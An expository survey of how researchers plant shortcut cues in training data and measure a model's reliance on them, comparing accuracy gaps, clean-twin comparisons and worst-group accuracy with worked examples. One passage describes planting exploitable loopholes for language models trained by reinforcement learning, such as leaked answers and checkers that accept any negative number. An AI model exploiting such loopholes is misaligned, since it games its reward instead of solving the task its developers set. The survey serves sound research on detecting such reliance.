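# Measuring how much a trained model relies on a planted shortcut

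## What a planted shortcut is and what "reliance" can mean

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, for instance photographs into "sheep" and "cow". Its makers supply labelled examples rather than writing the sorting rule themselves, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Many different rules can match the same labels, and training may produce one the makers did not intend. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word "shortcut" for a rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. One of its examples is a system that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The system had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could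 predict pneumonia fairly well from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

Accidental shortcuts are hard to study because nobody knows beforehand which cue the model will pick up, so researchers also create shortcuts on purpose. A planted shortcut is a cue that the experimenter ties to the label or the reward, and that lets a model succeed without doing the intended task. The experimenter then tries to measure how much the trained model uses the cue. Researchers use several metrics for this, and they do not all measure the same thing.

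### A red square on the sheep

In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows. They added a red square to the bottom right corner of training images of sheep and left the test images unchanged. The network soon learned to rely on the square to identify sheep, and at test time it frequently labelled sheep without the square as cows.

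In many experiments, the cue matches the label only most of the time. Suppose the training set has 1,000 sheep and 1,000 cows, and the experimenter puts the square on 950 of the sheep and 50 of the cows.

| | Red square | No square |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 950 (aligned) | 50 (conflicting) |
| Cow | 50 (conflicting) | 950 (aligned) |

The animal is the core feature, the property of the input that the experimenter wants the model to use. The square is the shortcut. Its presence points to "sheep" and its absence to "cow". An example is aligned if the shortcut points to the right answer and conflicting if it points to a wrong one. The alignment rate is the share of aligned examples in a dataset, written p for training data and q for test data. Here p is 1,900 out of 2,000, or 0.95. The experimenter can set q to any value. At q = 0.5 the square carries no information in this balanced task, and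 at q = 0 it always points to the wrong answer. A group is all examples with the same label and shortcut value, so the table has four groups, two of them very small.

The same terms apply to tasks without images. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, trained a small language model to decide whether a + b is at least 10, with "is a at least 5?" as the planted shortcut. The sum 7 + 6 is aligned, but 7 + 1 is conflicting because the shortcut gives "yes" and the right answer is "no".

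It would be a mistake to think of a model that picks up the square as simply malfunctioning. Suppose the animal in a picture looks like a cow, and on looks alone the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of cow. The picture also has a red square, which is 19 times as common among the sheep as among the cows (950 against 50). If looks and squares are independent within each class, the two pieces of evidence multiply, and the odds come out at 19 to 9 in favour of sheep. On data like the training data, "sheep" really is the best guess. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, derive the general form of this. For a model that has learned the training distribution perfectly, a shortcut value s shifts the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) by a constant,

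$$\lambda(s) = \log \frac{P(s \mid \text{sheep})}{P(s \mid \text{cow})},$$

written here for the sheep-and-cow case. The constant is log 19, about 2.9, when the square is there and minus 2.9 when it is not. Some use of the shortcut can therefore be optimal by the standard that training applies. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, accept this for their own synthetic data and count as bias only the reliance that exceeds an optimal classifier's.

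### Why experimenters plant shortcuts

Ordinary test data cannot show which rule a model has learned. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy task in which a network learns to tell stars from moons. In training, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. A rule based on shape, a rule based on location and a rule that counts white pixels (the moons are smaller) all solve the task, both in training and on new images drawn the same way. We can tell the rules apart only with images on which they give different answers. The network had learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the locations changed.

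An experimenter who has planted the cue can make such images to order, because they know where it is in the input and how strongly it is tied to the label. Planting the cue also makes a dispute over definitions matter much less. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, say that the field has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature, and they list three candidates: a feature that fails when the data shift, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that an adversary can easily disturb. The red square satisfies the first two by construction. It hardly fits the third, because it is large and plain, but that matters little when the experimenter has specified the intended feature.

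Planting a shortcut in the training data does not guarantee that the model learns it. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) checked this separately in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* They wanted to know whether methods that highlight the "important" words in a text find the words a model uses, so they needed models whose important words were known for certain. They inserted special tokens that determined the label into extra training examples, then tested the models on texts where the tokens alone fixed the right answer. The models trained with the tokens scored at least 99.7%. Models of the same design, trained on the original data, scored 50%, which is chance, so nothing else in those texts gave the label away.

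### Three ways of planting

The most direct method is to paste the cue into the input. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, added a box of 3 by 3 pixels to small photographs of ten kinds of object and chose its position according to the label. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, blended a handwritten digit into the corner of similar photographs, faintly or strongly, and in another task used composite pictures of birds against backgrounds matched to their class. In text, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, inserted a token before function words such as "the" and "of", and this token usually agreed with the label. Experimenters can undo the pasting, which gives them two versions of an input that differ only in the cue. However, pasting makes the inputs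 somewhat artificial. Bastings and colleagues worried that a model might handle texts with odd tokens differently from normal ones, and for their two-token shortcuts they also scattered single tokens through part of the ordinary data, where these predicted nothing.

Skewed sampling changes which inputs get into the dataset without editing the inputs themselves. Tsoy and Konstantinov did this with photographs of celebrities, choosing images so that hair colour, the label, was correlated with gender. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) describes a benchmark whose training sets draw 95% of their samples from matching pairs of label and confounder and 5% from the rest, with test sets that balance or invert the link. The advantage of this method is that the cues are natural. But tests that need a clean edit become harder, because a person's gender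 can't be removed from a photograph as a red square can, and a natural attribute tends to occur with other attributes.

For language models trained by reinforcement learning, experimenters plant a loophole that lets the model earn the reward without solving the task. They can leak the answer or weaken the checker. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, did both with math problems. In one version, the correct answer appeared before the question, disguised as a problem number. In the other, the grading program accepted any negative number as correct.

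### The model has to be able to learn the cue

A network may not rely on a feature even when that feature is strongly correlated with the label. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Learning from Failure*, using handwritten digits in which each digit nearly always appeared in its own colour. A network trained to name the digit got 50% right on test images where colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96% for a network trained on data without the correlation. When they instead trained a network to name the colour, with the digit as the potential shortcut, it got 99.97% right, compared with 100% without the correlation. Only the first network relied on the shortcut, which Nam and colleagues attributed to colour being easier to learn than the shape of a digit.

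A feature being easy to learn is not enough to make a model rely on it either. *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations* (2022) reports on networks trained on coloured digits, with colour matching the label at various rates. In some of them, the answers agreed with the colour exactly as often as the true labels did, as happens when a network uses the digit and ignores the colour. Colour dominated only when it matched the label often enough. Hermann and colleagues call the two factors predictivity, how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability, how easily a model can extract it.

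Experimenters design their data to encourage the model to use the shortcut. Lubana and colleagues made their boxes easy to tell apart so that the network would rely on them rather than on the objects in the photographs, and Wang and colleagues kept only hard problems, where a loophole is more useful. Even so, the outcome can vary between runs. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding tasks with planted loopholes and looked for the training step when at least half of a model's attempts exploited one. That step varied between training recipes and between repeated runs of the same recipe. The amount of shortcut in the training data is therefore a poor measure of how much the model relies on it.

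### Three questions under one word

Hermann and colleagues define reliance as the extent to which a model uses a feature "as a basis for classification decisions". Most researchers would accept this definition, but it doesn't specify what to measure, and the term covers at least three different questions.

Reliance can mean how much accuracy the model loses when the link between shortcut and label breaks. Tsoy and Konstantinov measure it this way. They train one network on skewed data and another, in the same way, on clean data, where the shortcut carries no information. They then test both on clean data and take the skewed network's extra errors as the measure of shortcut learning. This is the practical question a hospital would ask, but the loss of accuracy depends on the test data as well as the model, and it can have other causes. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis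 in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), which concerns detectors of faked speech, warns that some alterations of a recording damage the genuine evidence along with the suspected cue, which makes a drop in performance ambiguous.

Another question is how often the cue changes the answer. Here the experimenter alters the shortcut, holds the rest of the input fixed and watches the output, without asking whether the answer was right. *Belief-Sim* (2026) counts the share of examples whose predicted label changes when a shortcut feature disappears or changes. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines reliance in a similar spirit, for models that predict a quantity, and shows how such influence bears on error. Let h be the model's prediction, y the true value, and h̄ the prediction averaged over the values of the shortcut with the core feature held fixed. If in the new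 data the shortcut adds nothing to what the core feature already tells about y, the expected squared error splits in two:

$$E[(h-y)^2] = E[(\bar{h}-y)^2] + E[(h-\bar{h})^2].$$

The last term is the variation that the shortcut causes, and the model relies on the shortcut whenever that term is above zero. Under this condition, the shortcut's influence always adds to the error. The result does not make the first two questions equivalent, because the total error also contains the term for h̄, which can be large even in a model that never responds to the shortcut. The result also concerns squared error, whereas most shortcut experiments report accuracy, and a shortcut that makes some answers wrong may correct others.

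The remaining question is whether the model's internal computation uses the cue. A network turns its input into long lists of numbers, and those numbers may record the red square without the record affecting the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) makes this point in its title, where "decodability" means that a researcher can read the information out of the model's internal activity. A cue can also affect the computation without changing the answer. Suppose the animal in a picture gives odds of 100 to 1 for cow, and adding the square multiplies the odds for sheep by 19. A model that combines the evidence correctly still answers "cow", at odds of about 5 to 1. The square cuts the model's confidence from 99% to 84%, but someone who looked only at the answer would see no change.

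### Four invented models

We seldom know how much a real network relies on a shortcut, so it is hard to judge a score that measures reliance. We therefore use four invented models whose behaviour we stipulate. Their task has two equally common classes and a shortcut with two values, like the sheep and cows with the square. A model follows the shortcut when it gives the answer the shortcut indicates.

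| Model | Follows the shortcut | Does the opposite of the shortcut | Remaining inputs | Accuracy on the remaining inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | never | never | all; reads only the core feature | 90% |
| B | on 40% of inputs | never | 60%; reads the core feature | 95% |
| C | never | never | all; ignores the shortcut | 57% |
| D | on 20% of inputs | on 20% of inputs | 60%; reads the core feature | 95% |

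The arithmetic also requires two assumptions. First, whether an input belongs to the 40%, the 20% or the remainder is independent of its label and its shortcut value, and so are the model's mistakes on the remainder. Second, changing only an input's shortcut doesn't move the input to another part of the table or change how the model reads the core feature.

Model A is roughly what an experimenter hopes for, a competent model with ordinary errors. Model B is the standard case of partial reliance. Model C performs poorly for reasons unrelated to the shortcut, and is included because weakness and reliance are easy to confuse. The square affects model D's answers, but not in a consistent direction. A network could behave like this if the square pushed its answer towards "sheep" in bright photographs and towards "cow" in dark ones.

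## The accuracy gap between familiar and shifted data

The simplest measure of how much a model relies on a shortcut is the accuracy gap. This is the model's accuracy on data like the training data ("in-distribution") minus its accuracy on data where the shortcut's link to the label has changed ("out-of-distribution"). Researchers usually treat a large gap as a sign that the model relied on the shortcut.

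### What the gap measures

Let a be the model's accuracy on aligned examples and c its accuracy on conflicting ones. The accuracy on a whole test set with alignment rate q is then

$$A(q) = qa + (1-q)c.$$

The familiar data have the alignment rate of the training set, p. Subtracting one accuracy from the other gives

$$A(p) - A(q) = (p-q)(a-c).$$

Only the factor a − c describes the model. The factor p − q describes the two datasets, and the experimenter chooses it.

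Model B, one of the four invented models, follows the shortcut on 40% of inputs and is 95% accurate on the rest. On aligned examples the shortcut's answer is right, so the model's accuracy, a, is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.97. On conflicting examples the shortcut's answer is wrong, so accuracy, c, is 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57. The table shows the same calculation for all four models, with p = 0.95.

| Model | Aligned (a) | Conflicting (c) | Familiar data | Gap on balanced test (q = 0.5) | Gap on reversed test (q = 0) |
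|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 0 points |
| B | 97% | 57% | 95% | 18 points | 38 points |
| C | 57% | 57% | 57% | 0 points | 0 points |
| D | 77% | 77% | 77% | 0 points | 0 points |

Model B's gap rises from 18 points on a balanced test to 38 on a reversed one, though the model is the same. Dividing the gap by p − q removes this difference, because 18/0.45 and 38/0.95 both equal 40 points, which matches the share of inputs on which B follows the shortcut. Model C is weak but has a gap of zero, which shows an advantage of the measure: it doesn't penalize a model merely for being weak. Model D's gap is also zero, even though the shortcut determines 40% of its answers, because its two opposite responses cancel.

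Two published gaps are therefore comparable only if p and q match. *SpurAudio* (2026), a benchmark for classifiers that learn new sounds from a handful of examples, has ordinary test tasks, shifted ones and "hard" shifted ones. In the hard tasks, the background noise of a test clip more often matches that of examples from a different class. Accuracy fell from the ordinary tasks to the shifted ones, and again on the hard ones. A method with constant reliance would show the same decline, as model B does, so the decline alone is not enough to support *SpurAudio*'s interpretation that the methods rely more on backgrounds as the correlation gets stronger.

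Changing p in training, however, can change the model itself. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) reports on detectors trained to find buses and trucks, with colour as the shortcut. When the link between colour and class rose from 0.75 to 0.9, accuracy for trucks rose by 4.2%, while mean average precision for trucks (a standard detection score) fell by 21% on an unbiased test set. The training rate p isn't used to calculate the score on the unbiased set, so the fall suggests that the detector learned something different.

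The mixture of test examples can change which of two models looks better. Grunenwald and colleagues compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method meant to make a model use only features whose link to the label holds across several training environments. In one of their text tasks, the shortcut was an actor cue.

| Test texts | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 87.0% | 72.6% |
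| Conflicting | 57.4% | 67.1% |
| Clean | 75.9% | 71.6% |

The gap between accuracy on aligned and conflicting texts, a − c, is 29.6 points for ordinary training and 5.5 for IRM. But average accuracy across aligned, clean and conflicting texts is higher for ordinary training, 73.4% to 70.4%, because its higher accuracy on aligned texts makes up for its lower accuracy on conflicting ones. Clean texts are also not equivalent to an even mixture of aligned and conflicting texts, on which the ordinary model would score 72.2%, nearly four points less than it scored on clean texts. A single gap also averages over the classes, which may differ. In another comparison, at one training setting, accuracy dropped from clean to conflicting texts by 13.4 points in the negative class and by only 3.1 in the positive class.

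### When something else shifts too

The derivation assumes that a and c stay the same from one test set to the other, so that the two sets differ only in how many examples are aligned. Suppose instead that the shifted pictures are also darker, and that the model's accuracies on them are a′ and c′. The gap then becomes

$$(p-q)(a-c) + q(a-a') + (1-q)(c-c').$$

The last two terms have nothing to do with the shortcut. If darkness lowers model A's accuracy from 90% to 80% on every kind of example, A has a 10-point gap even if it never used the square.

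The size of the gap depends on how the experimenter breaks the link between the shortcut and the label. In a bachelor's thesis, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) tested the same networks on two shifted test sets. The training images were handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds. Each digit had its own small set of backgrounds, so the background alone identified the digit. One test set paired these backgrounds with the wrong digits, and the other used photographs the networks had never seen. With four backgrounds per digit, an ensemble that averages the predictions of eight networks scored 42.1% on the reshuffled backgrounds and 67.6% on the new ones.

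Only the pairing of digits and backgrounds is unfamiliar in the reshuffled images, so this test comes close to what the formula assumes. New backgrounds no longer point to a wrong digit, which should make the test easier, but they are also unfamiliar, which may make it harder. A network trained and tested on digits without backgrounds reached about 94% accuracy, so the digits themselves were legible. The ensemble's shortfall of about 26 points on new backgrounds could come from its reliance on the old backgrounds or from difficulty with the new ones, and the score doesn't distinguish between these causes.

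Hidayat was studying ensembles as a remedy, and the choice of test set also affected how well they appeared to work. Going from one network to eight raised accuracy by 4.6 points on reshuffled backgrounds and by 21.9 points on new ones. Someone who ran only the second test would think the remedy far more effective against this shortcut than someone who ran only the first.

*OoD Bench* (2022) calls the two kinds of change correlation shift and diversity shift. A correlation shift alters how features go together with labels, while a diversity shift brings in kinds of data that training did not cover. The paper places two widely used image collections, PACS and VLCS, mainly under diversity shift. In the usual PACS experiment, a network trains on photographs, paintings and cartoons and then has to classify sketches. It may do badly on the sketches simply because it was not trained on any.

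### Standard benchmarks as shifted data

Researchers who haven't planted the shortcut themselves often use an existing dataset from another source as their shifted data, so they know neither q nor what else has changed. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues checked how well this approach works for models that answer questions by picking out a passage in a text (*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, 2025).

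They took ten models trained on SQuAD, a standard question-answering dataset, including some of the most downloaded models of their kind and others they trained themselves. They ranked the models by accuracy on five other datasets that earlier work had used as shifted data, and separately by reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing the first name in the text when the question begins with "who". To measure reliance on a shortcut, they split SQuAD's validation examples into those the shortcut can solve and those it can't, and computed the relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second.

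If the shifted datasets expose shortcut use, the two rankings should agree. Štefánik and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

| Dataset used to rank the models | Agreement with the ranking by average shortcut reliance (τ) |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
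| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD itself (familiar data) | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

A second table in the paper gives 0.87 for TriviaQA and 0.78 for AdversarialQA, which leaves the order unchanged. At τ = 0.81, about nine in ten pairs of models come in the same order in both rankings. At 0.09, just over half do, which is close to chance. Two of the five datasets did much worse than the ordinary test on familiar data. The familiar data already reach 0.70, presumably because better models tend to use these shortcuts less, so even the good datasets add less than they seem to. With only ten models, the differences among the top four rows shouldn't carry much weight. Choosing the top-ranked model on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could mean choosing one with 23% more average dependence on shortcuts.

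Part of the explanation may be that the datasets share their shortcuts. If a shortcut works as well in the new data as in the old, q is close to p and the gap is close to zero, however much the model relies on it. To test this, Štefánik and colleagues trained a model on each dataset and measured its reliance on the SQuAD shortcuts. The average drop was 3.2% after training on SQuAD, about the same after training on NaturalQuestions, and around 15% to 16% after training on TriviaQA or SearchQA. So the datasets do share shortcuts. But this can't be the full explanation, because training on TriviaQA strongly encourages the shortcuts, and TriviaQA was still the best dataset for exposing them.

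On many image benchmarks, models that do better on familiar data also do better on shifted data, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, attribute this pattern to the benchmarks, whereas some researchers have inferred from it that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions that a shift must meet to reveal shortcut reliance, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they examined still had the pattern. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states one such condition, that the shortcut's correlation with the label must be reversed or sufficiently weakened in the shifted data.

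The invented models show what "sufficiently" means here. On familiar data, model B is 95% accurate and model A is 90% accurate. Model B's accuracy at alignment rate q is 0.57 + 0.40q, which stays above A's 90% as long as q is above 0.825. On a test set with q = 0.9, the shortcut is weaker than in training, but B still beats A by 93% to 90%. B's accuracy is only two points lower than on familiar data, and a slight change in picture quality could easily have a larger effect.

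Averaging over a whole dataset can produce a positive correlation between familiar and shifted accuracy even when the dataset contains examples on which models with higher familiar accuracy do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched the shifted data for subsets in which the correlation is negative. In one case, they trained models on four collections of chest X-rays to detect any abnormality and tested them on a fifth. Across all 71,433 images in the fifth collection, the correlation was 0.86. In a subset of 55,000 images, more than three quarters of the collection, it was −0.60, so models that did better on familiar data tended to do worse on that subset. For PACS, another image dataset, the largest subset with a clear reversal had only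 250 images, or 6% of the shifted data.

A search for reversals could turn some up by chance, so Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues chose the subsets with one group of models and computed the correlations with another. They found that random subsets kept the positive correlation and that the images most models got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversals. Shortcuts are not the only possible cause, however. According to *Accuracy on the wrong line*, noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative.

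A small gap on a benchmark with accuracy on the line is therefore weak evidence that a model is free of shortcuts. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about the work on misspecified benchmarks, relays the advice to prefer datasets without this pattern and to be wary of averages across datasets. Experimenters who plant the shortcut can avoid the problem more easily by setting q themselves and keeping everything else fixed.

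### Comparing the model with a clean twin

Another way to keep unrelated difficulty out of the score is to compare the model with a clean twin, a network trained in the same way but without the skew. Tsoy and Konstantinov measure how many more errors the model makes than its twin on clean data. Both networks are tested on the same images, so a hard test set lowers both accuracies.

Tsoy and Konstantinov used photographs with a handwritten digit in the corner. In the skewed training data, the digit matched the class in 127 of every 128 images. The clean data kept the digits but paired them with the photographs at random, so the cue still looked familiar. The table gives the error rates of four common network designs on clean data with a strongly visible digit, averaged over five runs.

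| Network | Clean twin's error | Skewed model's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 1.9% | 11.6% | 9.7 points |
| DeiT-Ti | 3.4% | 17.5% | 14.1 points |
| ResNet-18 | 4.3% | 25.3% | 21.0 points |
| VGG-11 | 7.2% | 52.4% | 45.2 points |

The accuracy gap varied almost fivefold, although the planted cue was the same for all four. The gap also depended heavily on how rare the exceptions were. When 15 of every 16 images were skewed instead of 127 of every 128, the gap for ResNet-18 shrank from 21.0 points to 7.2.

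A reference model matters most when the task is hard or the data are few. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compares networks trained on coloured digits with a reference model for grey ones, where colour can't mislead. With 500 training examples, ordinary training reached 69% accuracy on shifted data and the grey reference reached 82%. Only 13 of the ordinary model's 31 points of error therefore separate it from the reference. The other 18 have nothing to do with colour, though without the reference the 69% would look like severe shortcut use. With 2,000 examples, the figures were 90% and 93%.

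The accuracy gap includes both what a model gains from the shortcut on familiar data and what it loses on balanced data, while the twin difference measures only the loss. Suppose model B scores 95% on familiar data and 77% on balanced data, and its clean twin, model A, scores 90% on balanced data. B's accuracy gap is 18 points and the twin difference is 13. The other five points are what B gained from the shortcut on familiar data.

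The twin difference can also be large when a model doesn't use the shortcut. Suppose A were the twin of model C, which ignores the shortcut and has learned the core feature poorly. The difference would be 33 points, and none of it would come from C using the shortcut on the test data. The shortcut might still have caused the difference by keeping C from learning the core feature properly during training. Tsoy and Konstantinov deliberately count such damage as shortcut learning, and they divide the total among the network's layers. Their measure is therefore better for estimating how much the skewed data harmed the model than how much the finished model uses the shortcut. It also requires a second training run, and several more if results vary between runs.

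### A separate gap for each shortcut

When the data contain several shortcuts, we can't tell from a single accuracy gap which one the model uses, and a model that relies less on one may rely more on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset, UrbanCars, to measure this. Each picture shows a car on a background, with another object beside it, and the task is to say whether the car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. The background and the object each match the car in 95% of the training pictures, independently of each other, so both match in 90.25%, only the background matches in 4.75%, only the object matches in 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%.

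Li and colleagues calculate each gap by subtracting the accuracy on one kind of conflicting picture from familiar accuracy, which weights each kind of picture by its share of the training data. The background gap uses pictures where only the background conflicts, the object gap uses pictures where only the side object conflicts, and the combined gap uses pictures where both conflict. The following results are for ordinary training and for a method that reweights the training data using labels for the side object.

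| Training | Familiar accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 15.4 points | 11.0 points | 68.8 points |
| Reweighted by side object | 95.7% | 31.4 points | 0.5 points | 54.9 points |

Reweighting reduced the combined gap, but the separate gaps show that it nearly eliminated the object shortcut while doubling the background gap. For ordinary training, the two single gaps sum to 26.4 points, compared with a combined gap of 68.8, because when one cue fails, the other can still keep the answer right. When both cues point to the wrong answer, the ordinary model's accuracy is under 29%, well below the 50% that guessing would give on a two-way choice. A picture that is merely hard to read would push accuracy towards 50%, so a result this low is good evidence that the model is following the cues.

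Li and colleagues also found a shortcut that nobody had planted in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where many training pictures of cartons had a Chinese watermark across the middle. The researchers put a similar watermark on every picture in the validation set to make ImageNet-W. Accuracy fell by 10.7 points on average across the models they tested, and by 26.7 points, from 76.1% to 49.4%, for a standard ResNet-50.

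A watermark also covers part of the picture, so this drop alone could reflect damage to the image. Li and colleagues therefore measured accuracy on cartons separately. Adding the watermark raised it by 40 points for ResNet-50, which damage could hardly explain. The two measures sometimes differed sharply. One large model, pretrained by filling in missing parts of images, lost only 3.5 points overall but gained 30 on cartons. The watermark was a strong cue for that model too, but it seldom overrode the other evidence in pictures of other things.

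## Worst-group accuracy

The accuracy gap changes with the share of aligned examples in the test data. Worst-group accuracy removes that dependence: the experimenter scores each group separately and keeps only the lowest score. Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025), in *Invariance Pair Guidance*, define it in a form equivalent to

$$\mathrm{WGA}(f) = \min_{g}\; P\big(f(x)=y \mid (x,y) \text{ belongs to group } g\big),$$

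where f(x) is the model's answer to input x, y is the right label, and g runs over the groups.

| Model | Sheep, square | Sheep, no square | Cow, square | Cow, no square | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| B | 97% | 57% | 57% | 97% | 57% |
| C | 57% | 57% | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| D | 77% | 77% | 77% | 77% | 77% |

Accuracy on any mixture of these groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can't be lower than the worst-group accuracy. This lower bound is useful when you don't know what mixture the model will be used on.

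Worst-group accuracy is a floor on a model's accuracy only while each group contains the same kinds of examples. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports tests on bird photographs in which the species within the rarest group changed. Worst-group accuracy fell for most of the existing methods tested, even though the labels and backgrounds that defined the groups stayed the same.

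### Waterbirds and group-robust training

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) popularized worst-group accuracy. Its Waterbirds dataset consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto scenes of water or land. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. Of the 4,795 training images, 184 show landbirds on water and only 56 show waterbirds on land. In the test set, each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds.

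A network trained in the ordinary way classified every training image correctly. On test images, its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The average stayed high despite this failure because Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that data, so getting all of them wrong would lower the average by only 1.2 points.

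Sagawa and colleagues also turned the score into a training objective. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which grows as the model's answers get worse. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the loss of the group where it is currently highest. It keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with high loss. On photographs of celebrities, with hair colour as the label and gender as the shortcut, worst-group accuracy was at first 41.1% with either method. Both networks had fitted the training images almost perfectly, so there was little loss left to reduce in any group. When the researchers added a strong penalty on large network weights to prevent this fit, worst-group accuracy was 86.7% with group DRO and 37.8% with ordinary training.

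Later work adopted the score as its main measure. *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (2025) calls it a commonly used proxy for success in removing spurious features, and *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses it to compare methods on four image and text datasets. Its appeal is that it needs no clean twin or choice of q, and it measures what group-robust methods try to improve. It requires a shortcut label for every test example, which an experimenter who planted the shortcut already has.

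Worst-group accuracy is widely used, but it can vary considerably between experiments, even for ordinary training on the same dataset. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues report 60.0% in one comparison and 63.7% in another with more tuning. *Spurious Privacy Leakage* reports 34.4% for one group, while Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, reports 74.1%. Sagawa and colleagues' network scored 6.7% after a single pass through the training data, with an average accuracy of 93.8%. A new method's score therefore means little unless the same paper trains the baseline under the same conditions.

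### Weak models and shortcut users get the same score

Models B and C both score 57%, but only B uses the shortcut. In its worst groups, B gets 40% of inputs wrong because it follows the square and another 3% wrong because it misreads the animal. All of C's 43% error comes from misreading the animal. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) derives a similar split for a linear classifier on idealised data, where one component of worst-group error depends on the spurious feature and another on the core feature. A method can raise the score by reducing either component. If C learned to recognise animals as well as A does, its score would rise by 33 points, but its reliance on the shortcut would stay at zero.

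*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) gives the common interpretation that high worst-group accuracy indicates less reliance on the spurious attribute. This is true up to a point. If every group scores at least w, accuracy on conflicting examples (c) is at least w and accuracy on aligned ones (a) is at most 1, so the difference a − c can't exceed 1 − w. A worst-group accuracy of 95% therefore limits the difference to five percentage points, although the network may still encode the cue internally. Low worst-group accuracy, however, doesn't imply heavy reliance on the cue.

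The worst group can be an aligned one, where the shortcut agrees with the label. Sagawa and colleagues gave small groups extra weight in training, inversely proportional to the square root of their size. At a high setting, this overcompensated, improving accuracy on waterbirds on land at the expense of landbirds on land, an aligned group. Readers would miss this if a paper reported the lowest accuracy without naming the group.

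The repair is to report all the groups and subtract within each label. For sheep and cows, with A now standing for the accuracy of a group,

$$a-c = \tfrac12\big[(A_{\text{sheep, square}} - A_{\text{sheep, none}}) + (A_{\text{cow, none}} - A_{\text{cow, square}})\big].$$

This gives 40 points for B and zero for C, but also zero for D.

Subtracting within labels matters when one class is harder than the other. Suppose a model ignores the square and gets 80% of sheep and 100% of cows right. If the conflicting examples are 90 sheep and 10 cows, while the aligned ones are evenly divided, pooling the labels gives 82% accuracy on conflicting examples and 90% on aligned ones. The eight-point difference comes entirely from the mix of classes, since the difference within each label is zero.

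Some researchers instead compare the worst group with an average. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports worst-group accuracy beside average group accuracy, in which every group counts equally. B and C both have a worst-group accuracy of 57%, but their average group accuracies are 77% and 57%, so reporting both scores distinguishes the two models. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) applies the idea to language models trained by reinforcement learning to use tools, some of which learned to call a search engine because of a formatting cue in the question. It measures reliance as the highest group error minus the average error. But the model with 80% on sheep and 100% on cows would have a gap of 10 points on balanced data without using any shortcut, so the within-label difference is the better choice.

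### Sampling error and the downward bias

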